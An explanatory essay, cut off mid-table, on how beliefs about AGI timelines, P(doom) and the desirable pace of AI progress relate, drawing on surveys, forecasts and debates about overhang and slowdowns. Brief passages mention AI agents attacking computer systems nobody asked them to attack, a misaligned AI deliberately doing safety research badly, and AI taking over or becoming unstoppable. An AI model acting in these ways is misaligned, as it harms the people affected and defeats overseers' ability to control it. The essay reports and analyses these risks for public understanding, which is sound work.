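# How beliefs about AI risk relate to beliefs about AGI timelines and the value of AI progress

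## What the three beliefs are and how they are stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically useful human work at least as well as people can. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, how soon AGI will arrive, and whether faster progress makes the world better off. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Some people expect AGI soon, fear it and want to slow progress down, but a person can also expect AGI within a few years and want it even sooner, or think it is fifty years away and will be deadly.

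By late 2026 the best AI systems do expert-level work in programming and mathematics, and AI companies use them to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The same systems are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff thought none of the designs were useful (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) brought this result to a wider public.

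Researchers disagree about how close this puts AGI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability at 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own internal work and 41 times what Google sees.

### AGI and timelines

The term AGI dates from the 2000s, when people used it to distinguish general systems from "narrow" ones that could only do one task, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. Nobody needed a sharp definition then, but several competing definitions now exist, and Todd compares four in *Do we already have AGI?*. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A Google DeepMind group compares AI with the median skilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton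 defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at nearly everything cognitive. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty co-authors scored AI on ten cognitive abilities, with human level set at 100%; GPT-5, a 2025 model, got 57%. METR also lists definitions based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

The choice between definitions of AGI hardly mattered while AI was far from meeting any of them. Toner argues in *The term AGI is almost useless* that it matters now because AI is far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, people whom Toner takes seriously announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. They disagree partly about AI itself and partly about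 what "AGI" means.

A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the year AGI arrives. People usually summarize it as the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance, which leaves out how uncertain they are. Someone who is nearly certain that AGI will come between 2035 and 2045 may name 2040, and so may someone who thinks it could easily come next year or not this century.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, as part of a series run by the research group AI Impacts. They asked some respondents when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the series' term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.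 The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it. The word "occupation" may have made respondents think of physical work, or they may have estimated when employers would hand the work over to machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility.

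Even the format of the answer affected the forecasts. Researchers who named the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. These forecasts are three years old and AI has advanced a lot since, but there is no reason to think that people have become less sensitive to wording.

A more recent set of numbers carries a different trap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, AGI covers non-physical work only. The system must be on sale, must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people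 with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. (One way to earn the label, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, is high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, an online tournament about geopolitics.)

The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Because the 2050 date is conditional, someone who held exactly those two numbers would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, half of 80%. They would reach 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the experts' conditional forecast rises to 75%.

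The arrival date of AGI is separate from takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. AGI could arrive in 2030 and improve slowly for decades, or arrive in 2060 and lead within months to superintelligence, AI far smarter than people in most or all ways. The most important milestone for takeoff may be AI that can automate AI research, rather than AGI. Todd thinks such AI could appear before AI that can do most other jobs, and could bring fully general AI soon afterwards. Someone who agrees, and who thinks the danger comes from rapid takeoff, will worry about a date earlier than the one they expect for AGI.

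### P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The figure means little unless the person also specifies what counts as doom, the time frame, and the assumptions.

Extinction is the clearest outcome, but many people add permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future for good. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys four broad approaches to defining the worst outcomes, only one of which is based on extinction. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which had only 21 respondents, about 80% did not regard disempowerment as doom. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, complains that people use the term variously for AI takeover, human extinction, extinction through AI takeover, and the loss of all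 value in the future, and thinks the probabilities of these are pretty different.

Grace and colleagues tried three wordings of the question. The median answer for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%, both with no end date and with a limit of 100 years. When the question asked specifically about human *inability to control* advanced AI causing the same outcome, the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. No respondent saw more than one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, but anyone who compares P(doom) figures from different sources should expect discrepancies at least this large.

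The choice of average also matters. For the version with no end date, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Grace and colleagues cite a far more extreme effect of question wording, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

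Risk estimates also differ in what they assume. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives, or if it arrives in a stated period or at a stated speed. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, can truthfully put the risk at 20% (conditional on AGI arriving) or 10% (overall). In conversation, people seldom say which they mean.

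A probability can also depend on what people do about the danger. One wording in the LessWrong thread fixes the conditions by asking for the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A commenter objected that nobody will build it with present techniques, so the answer might greatly overstate the real risk, and that others would quote it as a forecast anyway. The commenter finds it more useful to ask how likely a bad outcome is given a particular set of facts about how AI behaves and a particular set of precautions.

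### The value of progress

The value of progress is the expected good minus the expected harm of AI advancing sooner or faster rather than later or slower. It differs from the value of AI itself. Someone may expect AGI to cure most diseases and still want it delayed by ten years because the extra time would make it safer. It is also possible to expect fairly little from AGI but want it as soon as possible. Most of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but respondents disagreed about whether progress should be faster or slower.

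They asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affects all projects equally. This assumption excludes rivalry, which matters because many people who would like the whole world to slow down would oppose a slowdown by only their own country or company.

"Humanity's future" leaves open whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, matter. On the impersonal view, the lives of people who may or may not come to exist matter too. Which view someone holds can change whether they think delaying AI is worthwhile. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a ten-year delay would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. For someone who counts only people now alive, that is worth about 80 million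 lives in expectation. But roughly 600 million people will die during those ten years, and if AI could have saved even a quarter of them through better medicine, the delay would do more harm than good. For someone who counts every life that might ever be lived, the percentage point applies to a population that could be far larger than the present one, so the delay looks worthwhile.

Background risk, or state risk, is the danger that accumulates each year while advanced AI is not in use. For people now alive it includes ordinary death from disease and old age, and for humanity as a whole it includes disasters such as nuclear war. Transition risk is the one-off danger of moving from a world without superintelligence to one with it, and safety progress is the rate at which research and preparation reduce that danger. Much of the argument about pace depends on how these compare. *Quick polls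 on AGI doom* asks how large the yearly existential risk unrelated to AGI is, and how much safer a pause of years or decades could make AGI.

### Three senses of "related"

To say that beliefs about risk and timing are related can mean at least three things.

Beliefs can be compared across people to see whether those who expect AGI sooner report higher risk. For example, researchers who expect AGI in 2030 might give an average P(doom) of 30%, and those who expect it in 2060 an average of 10%.

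The *within-person* question is whether someone would consider AI riskier if AGI came sooner. For example, they might put the risk at 25% if AGI arrives in 2028 and at 10% if it arrives in 2050.

Beliefs can be compared over time to see whether risk estimates rise when timelines shorten. For example, a forecaster might move their predicted AGI date ten years earlier after an impressive new model and raise their P(doom) in the same week.

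Earlier AGI can go with higher risk across forecasters, within one forecaster's conditional estimates, or over time, and any of these can hold without the others. Suppose Ruth expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk of extinction at 5%, while Omar expects it in 2055 and puts the risk at 40%. Here the forecaster who expects AGI sooner gives the lower risk. But Ruth would raise her estimate to 8% if she learned that AGI was coming in 2028, and Omar would raise his to 60% if he learned that it was coming in 2035, so both think AGI is more dangerous if it comes earlier. Now suppose that impressive new models lead both to expect AGI five years sooner, and that in the same year a method for controlling AI works better than either had hoped. Both might then lower their risk estimates while still believing that earlier AGI is more dangerous.

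Ruth and Omar may differ in more than their dates. They may also disagree about how hard it is to keep a very capable system under control, which for many people is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their view on a larger question. A comparison across people mixes all such differences together. The question put to one person holds the other factors fixed and varies only the date. A comparison over time includes the effects of whatever else happened in the meantime.

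The beliefs of a group can be independent in the same way. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the median answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%. This is evidence only about how the beliefs relate over time. In both years, respondents who gave earlier dates could still have been more worried, and any respondent could have believed that a faster arrival would be more dangerous. Surveys of opinion are only indirect evidence about whether AI really would be more dangerous if it came sooner.

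Studies of how these beliefs relate across people usually report a correlation coefficient, *r*, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means there is no straight-line pattern. If *r* is positive, the two quantities tend to rise together, and if it is negative, one tends to fall as the other rises.

The sign of the correlation between timelines and risk depends on how a study records timelines. If it records them as years, a sooner arrival is a lower number, so a negative correlation means that people who expect AGI sooner tend to see more risk. Ruth and Omar would pull the coefficient upwards, because the one who gives the later date also gives the higher risk. If a study instead records each person's probability that AGI will arrive by some fixed year, a sooner arrival is a higher number, so a link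 between sooner arrival and higher risk appears as a positive correlation.

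## Why timing and risk could be linked, and why they need not be

Any estimate of the risk from AGI by a given date depends partly on when AGI is expected to arrive. Two people who agree about how dangerous AGI would be can therefore give very different values of P(doom) by 2100 if they disagree about whether it will arrive by then. Whether the arrival date also affects how dangerous AGI would be is a separate and more disputed question.

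### Risk by a date

Divide the years up to some end date into periods. For each period, multiply the probability that AGI arrives in it by the conditional risk for that period, then add up the results:

risk by the end date = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that AGI arrives in the first period, and c₁ is the probability of catastrophe if it does. The p's are the person's timeline, and they add up to the probability that AGI arrives by the end date, which may be well below 100%. The c's include only catastrophes before the end date, so if AGI arrives in 2095 and kills everyone in 2110, that is not part of the risk by 2100. Disasters from AI that falls short of AGI require a separate term.

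Suppose Priya and Tom both put the conditional risk at 20%, whenever AGI arrives. Priya gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and Tom gives it 40%. Priya will therefore put the risk by 2100 at 18% (0.9 × 0.2) and Tom will put it at 8% (0.4 × 0.2), even though they agree on how dangerous AGI is.

A nearer end date makes Priya and Tom look further apart. If Priya gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 and Tom gives it 10%, their answers for 2040 are 14% and 2%. Priya's answer is seven times Tom's, compared with a little over twice for 2100. If the question had no end date and both were sure that AGI would come eventually, they would both say 20%.

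Two people can also report the same total risk while disagreeing about both how likely AGI is to arrive this century and how dangerous it would be. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century, and a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it does, will put the total risk at 9%. Someone who gives those chances as 15% and 60% will also put it at 9%.

Published figures often mix conditional and overall risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists three estimates together: 18% from a 2014 expert survey, 5% from a later survey, and 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The 18% is the chance of catastrophe if human-level machines exist. Ord's 10% is the overall chance for the 21st century, including the possibility that no such machine arrives by then. It would correspond to a conditional risk of 20% if he thought superintelligence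 had a 50% chance of arriving this century, or about 11% if he thought it had a 90% chance.

Scott Alexander estimates timing and risk separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. His risk estimates concern a later moment, the point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to, and, if they don't eliminate humanity, a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The combined risk is about 44% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). Readers who expect AGI much later can accept the 44% and change the dates, allowing for the gap between AGI and the point of no return, which Alexander thinks is as likely as not to last more than ten years.

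For the question of pace, what matters is how the conditional risk changes with the date. Priya and Tom think it is 20% whenever AGI comes, so a ten-year delay would postpone the danger without shrinking it. Someone who thought that the same delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5% would have a better safety reason to want it, despite having a lower P(doom) than Priya. (How long a delay is worthwhile also depends on what people lose by waiting.)

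### Why an earlier arrival could be more dangerous

The simplest reason earlier AGI could be riskier is that it leaves less time for safety research. McAleese thinks the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe could be 90% or more with no safety work at all, while Ord's 10% estimate assumes that humanity makes a serious effort. For a superintelligence that arrived in 2022, McAleese guesses 50%. Each further year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve. On these assumptions, the risk is 42% if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and 22% if it arrives in 2050.

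The assumption that progress follows a straight line is also a guess. Researchers may solve the easy problems first, which would slow progress later. But the number of researchers grows every year, and their work becomes more relevant as it gets clearer what kind of system the first superintelligence will be. McAleese assumes that these effects roughly cancel out.

McAleese thinks that such rough guesses are good enough, because most of the risks that grow during a delay are far smaller than the risk that safety research would remove. By Ord's figures, nuclear war, environmental damage, asteroids and natural pandemics together add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. McAleese guesses that a year of safety research would remove around 300 times as much. Engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technology pose a larger risk, about 8% for the century, or 0.08 points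 a year if the danger accumulates evenly. An aligned superintelligence (one whose goals fit what people want) might protect humanity from these dangers, which is a reason to want it early. But that benefit would outweigh the benefit of more safety research only if the research were less than a tenth as productive as McAleese guesses, or if the other dangerous technologies arrived within a short period.

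Extra years help only if researchers can do something useful with them. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that researchers could not have done much with extra time in 2023. He says the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" by comparison and thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

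If Amodei is right, conditional risk stays nearly level while AI is too weak to be worth studying, then drops quickly once researchers have systems that resemble the dangerous ones. In McAleese's estimate, it instead falls steadily. The forecaster Eli Lifland, of the research group AI Futures Project, agrees with Amodei that a slowdown would help now but doubts that a year or two is anywhere near enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

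The date AGI arrives is also only one influence on the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds depend on what developers and governments do, and so rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Alexander estimates that P(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that had plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre, rushed team that its company treated as an afterthought. That gap combines the effects of time, talent, money and priority, so time alone presumably accounts for less than 20 points.

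Institutions need time as well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the point that a sudden acceleration of technology would force decisions much faster than human institutions can normally make them, with little room for trial and error. This is mainly an argument about takeoff speed. A parliament that had three months to respond in 2060 would be about as badly placed as one that had three months in 2028, unless it had used the intervening decades to prepare. (Some surveys ask experts about slow and rapid progress separately for this reason.)

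Racing affects both when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. McAleese points out that a team building a safe superintelligence has to make it work and make it aligned, while a team that doesn't care about safety only has to make it work. The careless team is therefore more likely to win a close race. So if AGI arrives early, it may be because companies or countries raced to build it, and the risk could be high because of the race even if the early date itself did no harm.

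### Why an earlier arrival could be safer

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) contains the best-known argument that AGI could be safer if it comes soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, and a slow takeoff would give people time to learn from experience how to make the systems safe.

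This argument is compatible with thinking that extra time is good. If takeoff were equally slow whenever AGI arrived, a later arrival would add years of preparation. The argument works only if an early arrival makes takeoff slower, and if a year with very capable systems is worth more than a year before they exist. Amodei's argument about 2023 supports the second condition, although Amodei now concludes that companies should slow down.

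The hardware overhang, also called a compute overhang, links an early arrival to a slow takeoff. An overhang is a stock of chips much larger than AI developers are using, which lets a new system suddenly run at enormous scale. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates the worry with an imagined five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can use all the accumulated improvement at once, and AI makes several years' progress in a short time.

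A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post, estimated the size of the jump after a three-year pause. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was four times as good at running AI as the card before it, so three more generations would multiply the computing power that a dollar buys by 64. The commenter assumes a similar gain from better algorithms, which raises the factor to 4,096, and an eightfold increase in developers' spending, which raises it to about 32,000. This is probably far too high. The last two cards came out two years apart, so three years is probably too short for three generations, and the commenter assumes that the pause wouldn't slow improvements in chips and algorithms or growth in budgets.

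Cheaper computing also lets more people build dangerous systems. McAleese expects that only a few rich companies or governments will be able to afford superintelligence when it first becomes possible, and that the number will grow as hardware gets cheaper. In McAleese's worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. More teams would make racing worse and agreements harder. Small teams may also have no money for safety staff, and they are harder for inspectors to find than large laboratories are. McAleese still does not conclude that developers should hurry, because losing years of safety research could easily outweigh the benefit of having fewer builders. Slowing hardware progress would keep the number of builders small without losing those years.

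Another reason to prefer an early arrival is that people already know something about the systems involved. Large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, follow instructions in ordinary language and do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* thinks this makes them an unusually good basis for AGI that people can understand and monitor. Restrictions on large training runs could push researchers towards other designs that are harder to align. But the commenter also sees a case for a pause, because developers might then put more work into building on current models, while further training might weaken the link between what LLMs write and how they reach their answers.

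Critics of the overhang argument first questioned what "short timelines" means. One participant in the discussion of Altman's essay found the argument confusing, because if AGI came very soon, developers could still add plenty of computing power, and the overhang would be large. Another thought Altman was imagining a halt. If everybody stopped work on AGI for ten years, hardware might improve so much that a small cluster or even a laptop could run it.

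AGI could arrive ten years later because the problem turns out to be hard, or because developers stop work and then restart. In the first case, developers keep working and use new chips as they become available, so no unusual backlog builds up, whereas in the second, chips accumulate during the pause. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to worry about stopping and restarting, but it gives much less reason to hope that AGI turns out to be easy.

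Even a halt might not produce much of an overhang. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, factories and research, and the number of people entering the field, so AI would not quickly catch up to where it would have been without the pause. Developers would lose valuable time with advanced systems only if they used up the overhang within months, since those who stress the value of that time often expect it to last only a couple of years anyway. Commenters replied that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs. Companies would still buy chips to run existing models, hobbyists would still make the software more efficient, and newcomers would have time to catch up with the leaders, which would make the race worse when the pause ended.

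Heninger looked at other technologies and found no example of an overhang, which counts against the overhang argument. A counterpoint on the AI Impacts blog is that most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which a pause would stop, whereas the bottleneck in AI might be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. That might be true of a short pause, but AI developers are now such important customers of the chip industry that a long pause would probably slow progress in chips too.

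The critics also doubt that using every available chip would make takeoff gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two ways takeoff could still be sudden. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find much more efficient algorithms, and the same chips could then run a thousand faster and smarter successors. There is room for such efficiency gains, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. Alternatively, training might need far more chips than running the finished system, so developers could run many copies as soon as training ended.

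The excess capacity in both cases comes from software or the training process, and hurrying does not remove it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a similar result. Its largest overhang is in software efficiency, which is also the overhang developers use up fastest. If AGI is near and investment has not yet peaked, more money makes takeoff considerably faster. If investment would peak before takeoff anyway, raising it earlier does not change the top speed. OpenAI's route does not produce a slower takeoff in either case.

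OpenAI's conduct led some readers to question whether it believed the argument. Altman later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the supply of computing power. Participants in the LessWrong discussion took this as a sign that the argument was a rationalization, and one thought that releasing ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse. Another noted that OpenAI had described delaying GPT-4 to reduce acceleration, which fits poorly with a strategy of shortening timelines. These objections concern Altman's sincerity more than whether the argument is right.

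OpenAI's 2023 essay also said that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Its later *AI progress and recommendations* raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI approached the ability to improve itself. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman and other company leaders supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Someone could have accepted the overhang argument in 2023 and backed a slowdown in 2026 without contradiction if they thought a critical moment had come.

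### Lifland's 2022 estimates

In 2022 Lifland, posting on LessWrong as elifland, asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. Lifland knew of no earlier survey that had asked this. The numbers below are historical, and Lifland called them exploratory and very rough, but they illustrate how the decomposition works. The last column is the product of the other two.

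| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Suppose Lifland had become certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030 but had kept the same conditional risks. This large change in timeline would have raised the total risk by only about ten points, to 60%. Certainty that AGI would come after 2060 would have lowered it to 45%.

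The same change of mind has a much bigger effect on a risk estimate with an end date. If any catastrophe follows soon after AGI arrives, the risk by 2040 is about 21% using the first three rows. Moving all the weight to the late 2020s would raise that to 60%. Nearly all of the 39-point increase comes from AGI being more likely to arrive before 2040, rather than from early AGI being more dangerous.

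Lifland's conditional risks fall by ten points between the late 2020s and the middle of the century. That is less than half a point a year, compared with McAleese's guess of a full point. Lifland reached these estimates by considering how things might go well. Lifland gave a 10% chance to futures in which alignment turns out to be fairly easy, where timing would matter little. Another 20% went to futures in which people solve alignment mostly through hard technical work. More years would help there, especially by letting the field grow, although later AGI might also mean less time with powerful systems to study. A further 20% went to futures in which governments and companies coordinate to slow down at the right time. Lifland wasn't sure that later AGI was better in this case, because the leaders of a later race might not care about alignment at all. But more time might also bring more warning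 shots (accidents alarming enough to make people act), and Lifland thought that, on balance, more time helped slightly.

One commenter who replied had much shorter timelines and had previously given AGI about a 50% chance of arriving before 2030. The commenter had often said that people would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra was right about timelines. Her median date for transformative AI was then around 2040. Yet the commenter's estimate of the risk if AGI arrived in about 20 years was higher than that remark would suggest.

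Someone who expects AGI by 2030 has to imagine why it hasn't arrived by 2042. Perhaps Cotra was right and the technology was harder to build than it looked. Or perhaps something unusual happened. The commenter's example was a frightening AI accident in 2025, after which governments successfully ban AI for 15 years, until North Korea builds it. AGI would then be cheaper to make, the overhang would be larger and takeoff would be faster. The commenter was fairly confident that the risk was very high if AGI came soon, but very unsure about the risk if it came late.

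An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if AGI arrives in 2042, there is a 60% chance that ordinary technical difficulty delayed it until then, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 30%, and a 40% chance that a failed ban delayed it, in which case the risk is 80%. Their conditional risk for 2042 is 50% (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8). Someone with longer timelines, who sees 2042 as a normal date, might answer 30%, even though they agree with the forecaster about how dangerous each history would be.

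So even estimates of conditional risk don't directly measure what a delay would achieve, because they also reflect what the date implies about how the world got there. This applies to early dates too, since AGI in 2028 might mean that it was easy to build or that companies were reckless. Judging a proposed delay requires asking what would happen if governments or companies brought it about in a particular way. A ban that one country ignores and an agreement that every developer keeps could both delay AGI until 2042 but lead to very different risks.

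### Beliefs that affect both

Timelines and risk estimates can also go together because both depend on a third belief. An important example is the expectation that AI will automate AI research. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, would make AGI arrive sooner and could then make takeoff fast, leaving developers little time to find and fix problems.

Alexander gives recursive self-improvement as a reason to expect both earlier AGI and a shorter gap between AGI and AI that outdoes the best human geniuses. Alexander thinks nobody knows how strong the effect will be. Progress might take off, or it might fizzle out because automated researchers don't have enough chips for their experiments. People who expect it to fizzle out have reason both to predict later dates for AGI and to worry less about a sudden takeoff, even if they have never considered whether one belief follows from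 the other.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project track this process by a milestone they call the automated coder, the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In 2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

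Amodei's other reason for alarm was a security incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident is evidence about how AI behaves, and it would be worrying even if AGI were far away. But Amodei also considers how fast AI is improving, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that behaved no better could be able to take over the entire internet.

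Automation could also make AI safer if it extends to safety research. Alexander thinks that millions of AIs that do research as well as the best humans could probably solve alignment, so a great deal depends on whether they arrive before AI that humans can no longer stop. Alignment research may be harder to automate than most work, since part of it is philosophical and AI companies have less reason to train AI for it, and a misaligned AI might deliberately do it badly. Two people could therefore agree that automation will bring AGI by 2030 but disagree about whether it makes catastrophe more likely.

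Other beliefs can connect *later* dates with higher risk. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LLMs will never become AGI and that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will, probably in 5 to 25 years. Byrnes expects it to need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, and to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years. Tens of thousands of groups might be able to build it, and governments could do little to stop them. Byrnes finds it baffling that so many sensible people put P(doom) at 50% or less.

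Byrnes's views fit together much as Omar's did in the earlier example. Byrnes expects AGI later than many people do and estimates a higher risk, but still feels strongly that AGI would be better later than sooner, other things being equal, because technical alignment work is nowhere near ready.

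## Surveys that compare people's views of risk, timing and preferred pace

Byrnes's combination of a late AGI date and a high risk is one of several consistent with the arguments. Learning which combinations are common requires comparing the same people's answers about timing and risk, but few surveys include that comparison.

### Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security

The most direct measurement comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in AI safety and the wider field of existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees about both subjects, and 59 let them publish their answers.

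For this survey, AGI meant an AI system, or a collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the automation only had to be feasible. The median attendee gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Several people said they would have named an earlier date if the definition had left out physical work. The organisers also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

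The correlation between attendees' AGI dates and their risk estimates was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk. A straight-line relationship between the two answers accounts for about 6% of the variation in either one (the square of the correlation). Attendees' risk estimates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 24 percentage points, and it would still be about 23 among people who gave the same AGI date.

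Even this weak correlation is uncertain. If the 59 were a random sample from some larger group, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation in that group would run from about −0.48 to 0.01. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to none.

The cut-off at 2100 probably explains little of the correlation. Every attendee's 50% date fell between 2027 and 2045, so most presumably thought AGI was very likely to arrive this century. If so, those who named earlier dates gave higher risks mainly because they thought the danger was greater, not because they thought AGI was more likely to arrive before 2100. But the question covered extinction from any cause, and one attendee mostly had in mind indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not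 count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

The organisers also asked attendees whether people who work on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each danger, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Answers for takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into this danger, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer.

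Answering "less" does not mean that an attendee was unworried about a danger. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one danger means less for another, while others may have assumed that the whole field would grow. The most popular cause was preventing people from using AI to seize power, which 43 of the 59 attendees wanted to receive more resources. Someone might want to move money there from work on misaligned AI because misaligned AI already gets most of the attention. The organisers did not ask about the pace of AI progress, though one attendee wanted a slowdown or pause listed as a separate cause and would have given it "much more".

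### How selection changes a correlation

Critics objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views. One thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that widely read memos at the summit had promoted worry about people seizing power. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects people who worry about it, but thought many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. Another critic pointed out that the selection also affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. People who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety, and people who worry mainly about the harms of present systems often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to come.

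This selection distorts an average in an obvious way, but its effect on a correlation is less obvious and depends on how the selection works.

Selection can make a real link look weaker. Suppose eight people hold these views:

| AGI date | Risk estimates of the two people who give that date |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% and 30% |
| 2040 | 50% and 20% |
| 2050 | 40% and 10% |
| 2060 | 30% and 0% |

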